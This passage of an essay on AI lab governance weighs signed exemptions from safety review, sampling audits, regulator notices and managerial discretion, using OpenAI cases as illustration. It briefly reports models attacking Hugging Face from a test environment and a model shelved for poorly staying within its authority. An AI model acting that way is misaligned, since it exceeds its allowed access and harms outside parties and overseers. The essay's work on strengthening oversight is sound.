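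Many trigger rulings depend on both what a rule's words mean and what is true of the model. A company could let its lawyers decide only what the words mean. Counsel would write, for example, that "reaches the threshold" means a score above the limit in any valid test, and safety staff would report whether Heron Lite had such a score. Neither group could exempt the model without the other. Jury trials divide the work in much the same way, with the judge explaining the law and the jury finding the facts.

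The division would have helped with the narrow questions that Enron and Lehman asked their lawyers, because a lawyer who isn't allowed to assume the facts is harder to mislead about them. The division requires little more than a second person's time.

But some words don't divide neatly. For example, whether an improvement is "substantial" depends on both its size and the rule's purpose. Ethics boards have the same difficulty. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* reports that checklists for separating research from service improvement still leave subjective categories, and that a board may later disagree with the checklist's answer. One remedy is to make counsel define the measurement in advance, for example as a rise of five points on a named cyber test. The division achieves nothing if counsel chooses the number after seeing Heron Lite's scores.

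A lawyer should also interpret the rule before the launch it affects. If the text is ambiguous, the company could apply the interpretation that requires more review until it amends the rule. Nolan reported that OpenAI's critics asked for much the same over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Re-examining a sample of past exemptions

An outsider can review past exemptions without delaying any launch. Researchers in Gujarat used similar back-checks on pollution audits, as one part of a reform that made the auditors far more honest. For AI models, the outsider would take a random sample of the year's exemptions, run the missing tests where necessary, and report to the board.

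If the outsider re-examines a share *r* of the exemptions and *k* exemptions were wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is about (1 − *r*)ᵏ. With a quarter re-examined and four wrong, that is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, so the outsider has a 68 percent chance of re-examining at least one of the mistakes. If only one exemption was wrong, the chance of missing it is 75 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated mistakes than a single one, even if that one is disastrous.

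The calculation assumes that the outsider recognises every wrong exemption they examine. If they recognise only half, the effective share falls to 12.5 percent, and all four mistakes go undetected 59 percent of the time. Even a perfect examiner would have to examine about 53 percent of the exemptions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the four.

A company can improve the odds of finding a mistake, with the same number of checks, by concentrating them on the riskier exemptions. Suppose it granted 160 exemptions, and the riskier ones are the 40 that involved new weights or wider access. An outsider with time to re-examine 40 could choose 30 from the riskier group and 10 from the other 120. If all four mistakes are in the riskier group, the chance of missing every one falls from 32 percent under even sampling to 0.4 percent. If they are all in the other group, it rises to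 71 percent, so the method depends on knowing roughly where the mistakes are.

Sampling also deters wrong exemptions. If one in four were discovered instead of one in ten, the personal penalty needed to get the imaginary product executive to order a review of Heron Lite would fall from $1 million to $400,000.

Internal auditors could organise this. Gomez and colleagues propose an audit function that reports directly to the board and covers release gates, escalation and the controls on overriding them. They expect audits of governance to cost less and cause less delay than audits of the models themselves, and their results to stay valid for longer. They also describe an internal chief auditor working with outside specialists. The insider could handle confidential material while an outsider chose and judged the sample. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025)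 concerns reviews in which another organisation checks whether a company follows its framework.

The largest gap would be unrecorded exemptions, because an auditor who samples only from the file of signed statements will never see a model that skipped the process. The sample should come from the server logs, which show every model that staff or customers used. Even then, the auditor may arrive months after the harm or miss the problem, as a routine inspection did when it approved San Onofre's paperwork.

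### Telling a regulator or the public

A company could send each exemption, or a summary of it, to a regulator before the launch. The regulator wouldn't have to approve it, but could ask questions, compare companies, and notice if one classified every new model as a minor update. The proposals for reporting on internal models would give officials some of this information. If the company also published the exemption, competitors and watchdogs could examine it too, as they did with OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex.

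Notices can reveal trade secrets or help attackers find untested models, so public versions would have to be short and sometimes delayed. The volume of notices could also overwhelm a regulator. If thirty companies each sent 160 a year, the regulator would receive 4,800, most of them about trivial changes. Requiring notices only for models with new weights or wider access would cut the number sharply, but it would also give companies a reason to classify fewer changes as either.

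The strongest objection is that if a company notifies its regulator of an exemption and the regulator doesn't reply, the company may later claim that the regulator accepted it. The law would have to state that silence isn't approval, just as the American health department keeps its final authority over exempt studies.

### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.3-Codex under two of these rules

Suppose OpenAI had required signed exemptions in 2023. Without a statement signed by Kwon or one of his lawyers, the legal clearance that Murati says Altman cited would have had no effect, and GPT-4 Turbo would have gone to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). If Kwon had answered a narrower question, a signed statement would have shown what it was. If the lawyers really had exempted the model, the DSB would have received their reasons and could have disputed them.

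Murati sent the model to the DSB anyway, so the rule's only effect would have been that the review no longer depended on one senior executive's suspicion of her boss. A rule that anyone could open a review would have had a similar effect, since a junior engineer could have sent the model to the DSB without first questioning two executives.

Signed exemptions would have changed less for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had already published its reading of the rule and its reasons. A signed statement would also have recorded who chose the narrower reading and when, so the board could have seen whether the choice came before or after the launch plans, but it would not have forced a different answer.

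Letting anyone open a review might not have changed the answer either. A safety researcher could have asked whether the misalignment safeguards were due, but the SAG would probably have closed the case, since according to OpenAI it had already agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. The result depends on what reviewers need to close a case. If "no evidence of autonomy" was enough, they could have closed it the same day. If they had to rule autonomy out, just as OpenAI's teams now have to show that a security alert is false, they probably couldn't have closed it, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for it.

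OpenAI would then have had to restrict its staff's use of the model or strengthen its monitoring, and either would have slowed its engineers in February 2026. The model may well have been safe enough that this effort would have been wasted, but OpenAI would have had better monitoring five months before its more capable models attacked Hugging Face. It is unknown whether that would have prevented the attack, because the attack came from a test environment and the safeguards concerned internal use.

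### The case for discretion

Each of these rules takes some judgement away from people who may know better. An experienced safety lead can often see in ten minutes that an update is harmless, and a rule that overrides that judgement wastes the time of the few people who can assess a dangerous model. Wisconsin's reviewers had this problem before they introduced their form. They were using a full-time post to review projects that mostly needed no oversight, and once the form replaced that work, they moved the time to studies that needed it.

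Strict rules also delay safety work. When OpenAI moved paused research to more secure systems after the Hugging Face attack, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, which shows that the pause had held up that work too. A company could exempt urgent safety repairs and require the team to file an explanation within two days, but then product teams would have a reason to call their updates repairs.

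Rules can also make people less careful, because someone who has completed a checklist may feel that safety is settled. The reviewer in the 23andMe case answered both questions correctly without asking what a participant would have expected. Someone with broad discretion can look at the whole situation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's poor results on staying within its authority, although the company's framework had no threshold for that. A company that followed only its listed triggers might have released the model.

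Technology also changes faster than rules. Legislators wrote thresholds for training compute just before developers began to get large gains from longer reasoning. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it needed an approach "that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", about sixteen months after it issued version 2. Stelling and colleagues criticise discretionary wording in the companies' frameworks but accept that such wording may be pragmatic when the science is this uncertain. A rule that is too rigid may also fail, because a company that finds it unbearable can rewrite it, or press its staff to find that the model is under the threshold, as Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

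These are good arguments, but most of them support discretion to demand a review more strongly than discretion to skip one. The executives who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra needed freedom to be stricter than the written rules. A company can leave that freedom unlimited and still require a signature, a reason and the reviewers' agreement before anyone is more lenient than the rules. Dangers that no list anticipated are also a reason to let any employee open a review.

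Overload is the exception, because only discretion to skip reviews relieves it. A company should let people skip reviews in the kinds of cases where experience shows they are usually right to do so. It could start with a long list of exemptions and have an outsider re-examine a sample from each category. If the outsider finds no mistakes in 60 exempted filter adjustments, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent, and the exemption can stay. If the outsider finds three mistakes among 20 exempted distilled models, the company should start reviewing distilled models.

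Each exception and threshold could also have an expiry date, perhaps a year after its adoption. If the company forgot to renew an exception, the changes it covered would need a review again, and the product teams would have good reason to point out the lapse.
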